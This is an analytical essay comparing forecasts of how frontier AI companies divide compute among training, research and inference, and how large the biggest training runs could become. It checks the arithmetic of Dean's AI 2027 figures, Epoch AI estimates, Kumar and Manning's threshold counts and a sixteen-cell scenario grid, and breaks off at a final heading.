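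The number of agents gives a rough idea of the share at Anthropic. In early 2027, Dean's company runs 300,000 AI researchers on about 400,000 H100e. At that ratio, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need 40,000 H100e, which would cost $130–260 million a quarter at $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour. That is about 1–3% of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The estimate could easily be off by several times, because Anthropic's agents may each use more or fewer chips than Dean's, and Anthropic also runs agents on other platforms.

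Anthropic's figures for safety research give an upper bound on the share of R&D compute used for AI-driven work. In one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI R&D and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. If AI-driven work is part of the total, it used at most about half of the R&D compute, because 12% of any larger share would exceed all the compute used for safety. The real share could be much smaller, and it may include experiments that agents started.

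OpenAI has published growth rates but no levels. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of its research compute that went to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have been 1% or less at the start of 2026. Dean puts research automation at 3% of all compute in 2025, which is more than 1% of research compute, although he counts more than coding. Token use by OpenAI's internal agents grew only about 22-fold over the same six months. The growth rates may differ because the token count includes teams such as sales and finance, but researchers may also have moved to models that need more compute per token. OpenAI warns that neither figure measures research progress on its own.

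### Does the feedback sustain itself?

If better AI speeds up research enough, AI progress could accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. This would give a company a strong reason to move compute to research early. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for such self-sustaining acceleration:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

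The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, and find that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Each ECI point would then have to raise research effort by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

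To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that the similarly recent Claude Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. That is the median answer in a survey of 130 employees, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, according to The Decoder. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the threshold. But the 9% is an average over more than a year of rapid change, and the effect of the latest point could be larger.

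A different calculation in the same paper uses the allocation of compute directly. In it, the response of research effort to capability is γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. The exponent γ measures how well a more capable model makes up for running fewer copies. Cunningham and colleagues put γ at 0.15–0.3, based on the work of Villalobos and Atkinson, but for S they write "No data available".

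To reach the threshold, AI researchers' share of all research spending, including salaries (S), would have to be just over half if γ is 0.3, and even 100% would fall slightly short if γ is 0.15. By the same formula, the 9% estimate implies that AI researchers already take 29–58% of research spending, but Cunningham and colleagues think their share is probably still low. Either the fourfold gain is much too high, or γ is out of date, as they acknowledge. Dean's 6 to 35 ratio puts S at 15% even without salaries, so his scenario needs better models to raise research output far more than this formula allows.

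Acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one becomes free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and some of these gains have low limits. If a chip already runs a calculation at 50% of its peak speed, better code can at most double the speed.

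Another risk concerns the compute that Dean takes from training. Some algorithmic improvements only pay off in large training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues' appendix, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company trains with more compute. A company that cut its training share to pay for experiments could then discover methods that it had too little compute to use.

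Their calibration also leaves out revenue. A company that moves compute from paying customers to research gives up revenue that would help pay for future chips. Dean avoids much of this conflict by assuming rapid growth in total compute. External inference falls from 28% to 13% of compute at the company in his forecast between 2026 and late 2027, so total compute has to grow at least 2.2-fold to keep the same number of chips serving customers.

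## From total compute to the largest training run

A training share shows how many chips a company uses for training, but not how large a model they can train. To get the size of a run, forecasters multiply a chain of terms:

run size = world stock × company share × training share × run's part × chip speed × utilisation × duration

The run's share is the fraction of the company's training compute used for one run. When the world stock is measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), the chip speed is that of one H100, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

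Dean uses this chain to size the models in AI 2027. Agent-1 trains from July 2025 to February 2026, when he expects the world to have 18 million H100e. The leading company uses 9% of them and puts 40% of its share into training, which gives

18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 = 648,000 H100e

At 30% utilisation, these chips perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Seven months is about 1.8 × 10⁷ seconds, so the run uses 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Dean rounds to 4 × 10²⁷. The same calculation reproduces the figures for his other models to within rounding.

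| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company share | Training share | H100e in training | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 0.24 million | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 0.65 million | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 1.9 million | 2 × 10²⁸ |
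| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 2.3 million | 1 × 10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 2.9 million | 1 × 10²⁸ more |

The last two models build on Agent-2, so their training adds to its total. The number of chips used for training keeps growing through 2027, even though research takes over much of the training share. Rounding makes growth look faster than it is. The terms in the table give Agent-2 about 12 times as much compute as Agent-0, while the rounded figures give 20 times.

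Dean assumes that each model gets all the compute its company uses for training, which is probably the weakest assumption in his calculation. By his own account, the two runs he describes took 22% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and training as a whole took 40%. If Agent-1 received the same fraction of training compute as those two runs together, it would get about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it received only 7% of the company's compute, the share of OpenAI's 2024 spending that went to all its final runs, it would get 6 × 10²⁶. (That share would probably be higher in FLOP than in dollars.) The choice of share changes the result by up to a factor of six, more than any plausible error in utilisation would.

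A company may also decide not to train the largest model it can. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern, which would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. The chain is therefore a better guide to the largest model a company could train than to the one it will release next.

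### Growth in supply and in the leader's share

Dean expects the world stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He multiplies two yearly gains, 1.35-fold in the speed of chips of a given size and 1.65-fold in the chip area that manufacturers produce. He expects high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors to limit production. Capacity for each roughly doubles every year, but newer chips are harder to make, which reduces the gain by a factor of 1.2.

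AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines in 2023, and Dean expects them to use no more than about 40% by 2027, so the supply of silicon wafers does not constrain production before 2028. After that, he expects wafer limits to slow production growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips keep improving at the same rate, the world's stock of AI compute would then grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

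The leading company's share of world compute rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, so its compute grows faster than the world's. Dean describes the rise in share as 1.5-fold growth a year, which multiplied by the world's 2.25-fold growth gives 3.4-fold growth in the leader's compute. But his calculation of the training runs uses 1.4, and going from 5% to 20% in three years takes almost 1.6. Over three years, the leader's compute grows 31-fold with the lowest of these rates, 38-fold with the middle one and 46-fold with the highest.

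Rising revenue lets the leading companies buy a larger share of the supply. In Dean's forecast, Google and Meta also move compute away from their older businesses. Each used about 30% of its fleet for frontier AI in 2024, and by the end of 2027 Google uses 90% and Meta 80%. Smaller users' share shrinks, with the rest of the United States falling from 23% of world compute to 11%.

Frontier developers can all gain share at once if others lose it. Dean's figures, including those for China, add up to a combined share that rises from about 23% to 77%, also about 1.5-fold a year. That rise can't be repeated, because taking over all the remaining compute would increase a 77% share by a factor of only 1.3. After that, frontier developers as a group can't grow faster than the world stock. Dean's 3.4-fold growth therefore describes a three-year transition, and extending it into the 2030s would be a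 mistake.

### How much room is left

Epoch AI has estimated how far this concentration had gone by the end of 2025. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres then had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, which Epoch AI converts into a number of chips. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. The newer GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast and draws about 2,090 watts, so a fleet of only GB200s would be equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI has a mixture of chips, and Epoch AI's central estimate is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

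The estimate for Google DeepMind is much less certain. Epoch AI starts with Google's operating fleet of about 3.4 million H100e and assigns 46% of it to DeepMind, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%.

The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 medians. The shares are based on an assumed total of 16 million H100e operating worldwide, and the growth rates are based on its estimates for the end of 2024.

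| Company | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | – |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | – |

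Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the operating total. If the operating total was 12 million, Epoch AI's lower estimate, their share was about half.

In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI calculates how long the leading companies can keep outgrowing everyone else. It supposes that Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's compute and that their compute quadruples every year, while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

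share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

This gives the two companies 36% of the world's compute after two years, 63% after four and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. They would have all of it after about five and a half years.

The result depends on a small difference between two uncertain growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, world compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year it measured. At that rate, two companies that quadruple their compute every year go from 20% of world compute to 80% in just over three years. If their compute only triples each year, the same rise takes almost ten years. The result also depends on the number of companies. If all five in the table start with a combined 38% and their share grows by a third each year, they reach 80% in about two and a half years.

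As the leading companies approach the limit of their share of total compute, increases in that share stop contributing to growth in the largest training run. For these companies to keep quadrupling their compute, chip production would have to accelerate, and Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. It does not expect AI progress to stop if compute grows more slowly, because companies can still train new models with the chips they have. One company could also keep taking share from its rivals, so the largest run could grow faster than the group's total compute for a while.

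### Limits on duration and construction

Longer runs have also contributed to growth. The time that frontier language models spend in training has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, but there is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing. A company that wants to finish on a certain date has to start earlier if the run is longer, and so has to use older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length L is proportional to

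L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the extra training time and the second is the penalty for starting early. Their product is largest when the length of the run, L, is 1/g, where g is the continuous annual rate of improvement. Epoch AI assumes that each year better algorithms make training three times as efficient and hardware performance per dollar rises 1.35-fold. Together these give about a 4.05-fold improvement a year, so g is ln(4.05), or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

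On the current trend, frontier training runs will reach the optimal length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 of that annual growth, so without them compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once. In Dean's forecast, training Agent-2 takes about 11 months, which is longer than the optimum but within Epoch AI's interval of 6 to 14 months. Stopping the run at 8.6 months would reduce its compute by about a fifth.

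Construction time limits both the world's stock of AI compute and each company's share of it. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent a small cluster almost immediately and buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. A large data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds about a year between the decision to invest and the first evidence of whether it paid off, and investors are likely to wait for that evidence before committing ten times more.

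OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion when Epoch AI made this argument, and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expects the longer delays to push this back to around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year. The delays are uncertain, since xAI built the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and OpenAI plans to triple its compute spending in 2026, with no slowdown yet.

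Training runs can keep growing quickly after growth in a company's total compute slows, if the company puts a larger share of that compute into one run. Epoch AI thinks this could sustain fivefold annual growth for another one to two years. If total compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the run's share has to grow 2.3-fold a year. A run that uses 10% of the company's compute now would use 23% next year and 52% the year after, and would need more than 100% in the third year. Cheaper chips would allow perhaps one more year. This conflicts with Dean's forecast that the training share will fall.

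The chain can also be used to check a forecast made by extending a trend. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. In the same report, installed capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold over five years. The largest run would have to make up the remaining factor of 16 by using a larger share of the world's chips or running for longer. Lengthening runs from 100 days to 8.6 months would cover a factor of 2.6. The run would then need about 15% of world capacity, six times its present 2.5%. A company with 37% of the world's compute could supply that by putting 40% of its compute into a single run. That is possible, but it leaves little room for further growth after 2030.

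### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning use a similar chain to predict how many models will exceed the compute thresholds that regulators use. They do not follow individual companies. Instead, they work with totals for the world and then divide the training compute among models:

1. Total AI compute grows 4.1-fold a year.
2. Training takes 40% of the total at first and 30% later.
3. The largest run takes a share of that year's training compute drawn at random from between 5% and 50%.
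4. Smaller models share the rest, in a pattern based on past models in Epoch AI's database.
5. The model counts the runs above each threshold and repeats the process 1,000 times.

The median result is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306.

The largest-run share in the third step replaces both the company share and the part of the company's training compute that goes into one run. If the leading company does a quarter of the world's training and puts half of its training compute into one run, the largest-run share is 12.5%. In Dean's forecast, the leader has 22% of the frontier developers' compute at the end of 2024 and 26% at the end of 2027. These percentages would equal the largest-run shares if every developer used the same fraction of its compute for training and the leader put all of its training compute into one run.

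Past shares have varied about as widely as the range from 5% to 50%. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP up to about the middle of 2025, most with an estimate of their training compute. Among the listed models from 2023, Gemini 1.0 Ultra accounts for 49% of the estimated compute. In 2024, the two largest models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, account for 12% each. In the first half of 2025, xAI's Grok-3 accounts for 56%, but five other large models from those months have no estimate. If each used as much compute as Claude Opus 4, Grok-3's share would be 29%. Including smaller models would reduce all these shares somewhat. Many of the estimates come from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

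A simplified version of Kumar and Manning's calculation shows how much this share matters. Suppose that each order of magnitude below the largest run contains the same number of models. If T is the year's training compute and s the largest-run share, the number of models above a threshold is

number = (1 ÷ s) × ln(s × T ÷ threshold)

With a share of 15%, for example, there are about 15 models within a factor of ten of the largest. The table starts with 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute in 2023, roughly the sum for that year's models on Epoch AI's list. Total compute then grows 4.1-fold a year, and the training share falls from 40% to 30% in 2027.

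| Largest-run share | Largest run in 2028 | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | about 340 |
| 15% | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | about 150 |
| 50% | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | about 60 |

A higher share makes the largest run bigger but leaves less compute for everyone else, so fewer models pass the threshold. The range in the last column is wider than Kumar and Manning's 90% interval, which suggests most of their stated uncertainty could come from the share alone.

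The training share has much less effect on the number of models than on the size of the largest run. Halving the share in every year from 2024 makes the largest run exactly half as big, but it removes only about 23 of the 150 models in the middle row, because most of them are well above the threshold by 2028 and stay above it at half the size. Kumar and Manning test other allocations between training and the remaining uses in their Appendix H. Such a test can show that the number of models is robust, but it gives little assurance about the size of the largest run.

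### Dean's growth rate applied to the world

In calculating the growth rate for their first step, Kumar and Manning mistakenly draw on Dean's 3.4-fold figure for the leading company as if it described the world's compute. Dean's figure for the world is 2.25-fold.

In the worst case, the whole 4.1-fold rate is too high by that factor, and the correct rate is about 2.7. The simplified calculation with a 15% largest-run share then gives about 110 models by the end of 2028 instead of about 150. The largest run in 2028 becomes eight times smaller because the error compounds over five years. If Dean's figure accounts for only half of the 4.1, the calculation gives about 130 models, and the largest run is almost three times smaller.

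The mistake may matter less than this suggests, because the companies that train notable models are not typical of the world's chip users. In Dean's forecast, the frontier developers' combined compute also grows about 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027. If Kumar and Manning's total is really the compute of these companies, the rate is reasonable and only the label is wrong. The rate would still be too high for 2028. The frontier developers would already have 77% of the world's compute, and the world's total would grow 2.25-fold, so theirs could grow 2.9-fold at most.

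Kumar and Manning also ran their model on the years 2020 to 2023. This backcast is a useful test of how they spread compute among models, but it can't confirm the total and the training share separately. The number of models depends only on the product of the two, so a total twice its true size and a training share half its true size would give the same result as the true values. The period also contains only four of the models on Epoch AI's list, all from 2023, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method predicts models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

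### Starting from the largest run

Forecasters can also project the largest run directly and leave allocation until the end. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) multiplies the money invested in the largest training cluster by the performance per dollar of its chips and the length of the run. In the median scenario, investment grows about threefold a year and reaches $200 billion in 2030. Performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, and the length of the run starts at 100 days and grows about 13% a year. Together, these rates increase the compute of the largest run about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical trend of 4.6-fold that Epoch AI wants the forecast to continue.

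Epoch AI then uses the historical distribution of model sizes to fill in the smaller models, adjusting it to match a forecast of how many models will come within a factor of ten of the largest run. It projects 235 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. The projection is 61 in a conservative scenario, where investment in the largest cluster stops at $30 billion, and 528 in an aggressive one with a $1 trillion cluster. In the median scenario, all the models together use about five times as much training compute as the largest one, so the largest run accounts for about 20% of the total.

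This method doesn't require guessing a company share or a training share, but Epoch AI has to consider both when it checks whether the world could supply enough power for all the runs. Its first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed too much power, so it cut the median scenario's largest investment by about a third, to $200 billion, and halved the aggressive scenario's, to $1 trillion. After the change, training in the median scenario needs about 50 of the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects AI data centres to have in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible, partly because of the argument that training and inference should each get about half of compute.

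But the 50 gigawatts cover only the runs that produce notable models, not the experiments behind them. In 2024, final runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on development compute. If the same ratio held for power in 2030, development would need about 500 gigawatts, five times the expected total for all AI. The median scenario therefore requires final runs to use a much larger share of development compute than they did at OpenAI, while Dean expects the training share to fall by half.

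## Crossing supply and allocation scenarios in a grid

AI Economy Timelines, a project from May 2026, estimates the size of the largest training run in each year from 2024 to 2040. It uses a grid of sixteen scenarios, which combine four supply cases with four allocation cases.

An automated pipeline wrote the project's findings, and the allocation shares are default values with no outside source. The results are therefore not evidence about the future. But the project publishes most of the numbers behind its cells, so anyone can recalculate them, and a careful human forecaster could also make the mistakes that turn up.

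### Building the cells

The supply side, set out in AI Economy Timelines' *Supply Capacity Model* (2026), starts with four separate limits on the number of H100e in use each year. They are the chips that manufacturers have delivered, the chips that the available power can run, the chips that data centres have room for and the chips that companies can afford. The lowest limit determines the stock, and

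usable compute = lowest limit × peak speed × seconds per year × utilisation

| Supply case | Usable compute in 2040 | What limits supply |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.65 × 10³¹ FLOP | Capital until 2036, then chips |
| Plentiful capital | 2.89 × 10³¹ FLOP | Mostly chips until 2027, capital until 2034, then chips |
| Chip shortage | 6.54 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Capital until 2026, then chips |
| Power shortage | 6.64 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Capital until 2026, then data-centre space |

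The case names are somewhat misleading. In the case with plentiful capital, capital is the tightest limit for seven years. In the power shortage case, companies run out of places to install chips, and electricity is never the tightest limit.

On the allocation side, AI Economy Timelines' *Allocation Layer* (2026) divides usable compute among six uses. It sets each use's share for 2024, 2030 and 2040 and interpolates linearly between those years. "Training" excludes post-training, which has its own row. Three more terms convert the training share into the compute for a single training run. The table shows the values for 2040.

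| | Base | Inference-heavy | Training race | Research acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 65% | 78% | 45% | 55% |
| Training | 18% | 10% | 35% | 18% |
| Research experiments | 10% | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| Post-training | 4% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Safety and evaluation | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Reserved or idle | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Frontier developers' part of training | 55% | 50% | 65% | 55% |
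| Concentration: largest run's part of that | 5% | 3% | 15% | 7% |
| Allowance for scattered chips | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The last row reduces the run because some of the chips are too far apart, or in clusters too small, to work on it together. With base supply and base allocation, the largest run in 2040 is

1.65 × 10³¹ × 0.18 × 0.55 × 0.05 × 0.85 = 6.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The same multiplication reproduces the other fifteen cells to within rounding. They are given here in units of 10²⁸ FLOP.

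| Supply | Inference-heavy | Base | Research acceleration | Training race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful capital | 3.5 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 93.8 |
| Base | 2.0 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 53.4 |
| Power shortage | 0.80 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 21.5 |
| Chip shortage | 0.78 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 21.2 |

The grid's cells for 2030 do not match the supply model. Base compute in that year is 1.35 × 10³⁰ FLOP in the supply findings but 1.84 × 10³⁰ FLOP in the allocation findings. The size of the gap varies across the other supply cases. In the supply findings, 2030 compute is lower under the chip shortage than under the power shortage, but in the grid it is higher. The two documents agree on 2024 and 2040, so checking only the first and last years would miss these differences.

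### Does allocation matter more than supply?

The spread across the sixteen cells in 2040 is about 120-fold (9.38 × 10²⁹ divided by 7.84 × 10²⁷), not the roughly 50-fold given in the project's summary. That figure may have come from the base cell, which grows 50-fold between 2024 and 2040. Because every cell is a product, the total spread is the product of the spreads along the two axes. Moving from the inference-heavy case to the training race makes the largest run 27 times bigger, and moving from the chip shortage to plentiful capital makes it 4.4 times bigger.

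From numbers like these, the project concludes that allocation "dominates" supply. This is correct as arithmetic, but most of the gain comes from something other than the division of compute among uses. With base supply, the training race has a largest run 7.7 times the size of the base case's, and that gain breaks down as follows:

7.7 = 1.9 (training share) × 1.2 (frontier developers' part) × 3 (concentration) × 1.1 (scattered chips)

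Giving training 35% of compute instead of 18% accounts for less than a doubling. The largest factor is concentration, the share of frontier developers' training compute that goes into one run. The project lists it as the unsourced number that most influences the results.

The four allocation cases would differ by a factor of 5.4 if concentration stayed at 5% in all of them, not much more than the factor of 4.4 for supply. If the training share were the only thing that varied, they would differ by a factor of 3.5, and supply would matter more than allocation.

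The supply axis also covers a narrower range than the estimate it is based on. The project takes its 2030 chip stock from an Epoch AI estimate with a median of 100 million H100e and a range from 20 million to 400 million, a factor of 20. In the grid, the four supply cases differ by a factor of less than 4 in 2030, while the allocation cases differ by a factor of 7. If the grid had used Epoch AI's full range, supply would have made a larger difference than allocation in that year. Because the result depends on how far apart the cases are, the two axes can be meaningfully compared only if their cases are about equally extreme.

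The concentration values also look low compared with other forecasts. In the base case, the largest run's share of all training compute in 2040 is 0.55 × 0.05 × 0.85, or 2.3%. It is 1.2% in the inference-heavy case, 3.1% with research acceleration and 9.3% in the training race. Kumar and Manning draw this share from a range of 5% to 50%, so three of the four cases fall below their minimum. In Epoch AI's median scenario, it is about 20% in 2030. Using 20% for the base cell in 2040 would make its largest run about 8.6 times bigger, a larger change than switching to the training race case.

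In its first notes on the allocation model, AI Economy Timelines suggests that the realistic concentration may be 20–25% and that using that range would bring the training-race results about ten times closer to the historical trend. But raising concentration from 15% to 25% makes a run only 1.7 times larger.

In the research acceleration case, the largest training run in 2040 is about a third bigger than in the base case, although both cases give training the same 18% share. The whole increase comes from raising concentration from 5% to 7%, partly offset by a bigger allowance for scattered chips. The project does not explain why faster research would concentrate training in this way. In Dean's forecast, growing research takes much of the compute that training used before.

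### The past should be the same in every cell

The project dates from May 2026, but its cells give different values for the largest training run of 2024, from 8.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one to 1.74 × 10²⁷ in another. Uncertainty about the past is legitimate, but it is unrelated to whether companies will race to train bigger models in the 2030s, so it belongs in an error range around a common starting point.

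Part of the 120-fold spread in 2040 comes from this disagreement about starting values, since the fastest cell starts at 1.8 times the value of the slowest. If both started from the base value and kept their own growth, they would end about 65-fold apart.

The base value, 1.39 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run of 2024, is itself far too high. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, so the base value is at least 14 times the compute of any 2024 model in those data. It is also 28 times the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o.

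The error probably comes from the amount of compute that the grid assigns to frontier training. In the grid, training takes 30% of the world's usable compute in 2024, and frontier developers account for 65% of that, or 19.5% of the total. By Dean's estimates, frontier developers had only about 23% of the world's compute for all purposes at the end of that year. They would have had to use 85% of it for training, leaving 15% for serving customers, experiments and post-training. If they instead put 7% into final runs, as OpenAI did with its spending in 2024, the same formula gives a largest run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still too high, but by much less.

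A high starting point also undermines the comparison with the historical trend, because the date when the trend overtakes the cells mostly reflects how far apart they started. The project starts the trend at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, about 1/140 of its own base cell for that year, and extends it at sixfold annual growth. The trend then overtakes the cells around 2027 or 2028. If it also started at 1.39 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it would pass every cell within a year. The gap between the trend and the highest cell in 2030 would then be about 500-fold, compared with the project's figure of about threefold.

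For 2026 the base cell gives 9.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the 40% utilisation implied by the project's figures for 2024, a run of that size would need about a million H100e for 8.6 months. OpenAI's largest training run so far produced GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the chips were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100e. OpenAI would have needed around four times as many to match the base value, but the reported chip count is only a lower bound, so it doesn't refute that value.

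The project acknowledges that it has never run the grid on earlier years. A backcast would have immediately revealed the problem with the starting value. It could also have shown whether the low concentration values for later years continue a real trend.

### What the corners mean

The actual value could be above the highest cell or below the lowest. The probability that it lies between them depends on factors the grid leaves out.

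The five terms in the chain can show how much this matters. Between the lowest and highest corners, supply varies by a factor of 4.4, the training share by 3.5, frontier developers' part by 1.3, concentration by 5 and the allowance for scattered chips by 1.2. Suppose that each term follows a log-normal distribution and has a 10% chance of falling below its lowest value in the grid and a 10% chance of exceeding its highest. If the terms are independent, the logarithms of their ranges combine as a root of squares:

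√(1.49² + 1.25² + 0.26² + 1.61² + 0.17²) = 2.54

If the five terms vary independently, the 80% interval for the largest run spans a factor of about 13, because the terms are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. The corners, which are 120-fold apart, would then contain about 98% of outcomes. If the terms always rose and fell together, which is also consistent with the same sixteen numbers, the 80% interval would be the full 120-fold range and a fifth of outcomes would lie beyond the corners.

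The grid combines the two assumptions. The four terms within an allocation case move together, because the training race raises them all at once. Supply and allocation vary independently in the grid, so each allocation case is the same in every supply scenario.

That independence is hard to defend, because a company short of chips may need to put more of its training compute into one run to train a competitive model. In the cell with a chip shortage and base allocation, tripling concentration to 15% would raise the largest run from 2.8 × 10²⁸ to 8.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is more than in the base cell. The project mentions this possibility, and also that a shortage of data-centre space should leave chips more scattered, but the cells don't include either effect.

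Capital is also connected to allocation. Plentiful capital could come from investors who expect a training race, or from the revenue of a company that uses most of its chips to serve customers. The grid includes both combinations on equal terms. Before looking at the range, a forecaster could remove cells that make little sense or let some allocation shares depend on supply.

The shares of the six uses have to add up to 100%. The project checks this, and all four columns pass. But a column can pass whichever use shrinks to make room for another, so a case labelled only "more research" is incomplete. In the research acceleration case, experiments gain ten percentage points over the base case, all of them from inference. If the ten points came from training instead, its share would fall to 8%, and the largest run in the cell with base supply would drop from 9.1 × 10²⁸ to about 4.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP.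 If every other use shrank by the same proportion, training would get 16% and the run would be about 8.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### Intervals inside scenarios

Epoch AI's forecast of how many AI models will exceed compute thresholds has six inputs. Three differ between the conservative, median and aggressive scenarios, and the forecast samples the other three at random within each scenario. The table shows the scenario inputs for 2030 and the resulting counts.

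| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Each scenario has an 80% interval, which comes from randomly drawing the price-performance of chips, the length of the largest run and the way compute is spread over models of different sizes. The interval around the median scenario takes the $200 billion cluster and the other two scenario inputs as given, so it covers only the uncertainty that remains if that scenario comes true.

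Three inputs with three values each would make a grid of 27 cells. Epoch AI uses three of these cells, with all the inputs low, all at their median or all high. This is easier to read but hides how the inputs interact. For example, investment could stay low while many companies train models near the frontier. Epoch AI writes that its conservative combination of low investment and high concentration "isn't necessarily likely" and that it chose this combination because it gives the lowest counts.

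Whether high concentration belongs in the low or high scenario depends on the quantity being forecast. It belongs in the low scenario for the number of models, but in the high scenario of the AI Economy Timelines grid, where the output is the size of the largest run. Using the same scenarios for both quantities will understate the range of at least one of them.

Epoch AI connects its inputs in a few places. In the aggressive scenario, the number of models near the frontier is always 18% of all notable models, so the two grow together. Epoch AI also asked 13 of its staff to forecast two inputs and chose values that roughly matched the averages. By checking against the likely supply of power, it also tied investment in the largest run to the needs of all the runs combined.

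Its sensitivity analysis shows how hard it is to choose a grid's axes. The number of models near the frontier has a large effect on the forecast at first, but little by 2030, when 10²⁶ FLOP will be far below the frontier in every scenario. The spread of compute over models of different sizes has a more consistent effect, and using the 2010 pattern instead of the 2017 one can change the model counts by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI still included this spread in the intervals and made investment a scenario input, because readers can picture a $200 billion cluster more easily than a change in the shape of a distribution.

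Unlike the sixteen-cell grid, this model has been tested against past data. Using data up to 2022, Epoch AI predicted the number of new models in 2024 above each of four thresholds and was wrong by 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. The test extended the past trend in training compute directly instead of calculating it from investment and the other inputs, so it supports the general method more than the scenario values.

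### When to sample and when to use a grid

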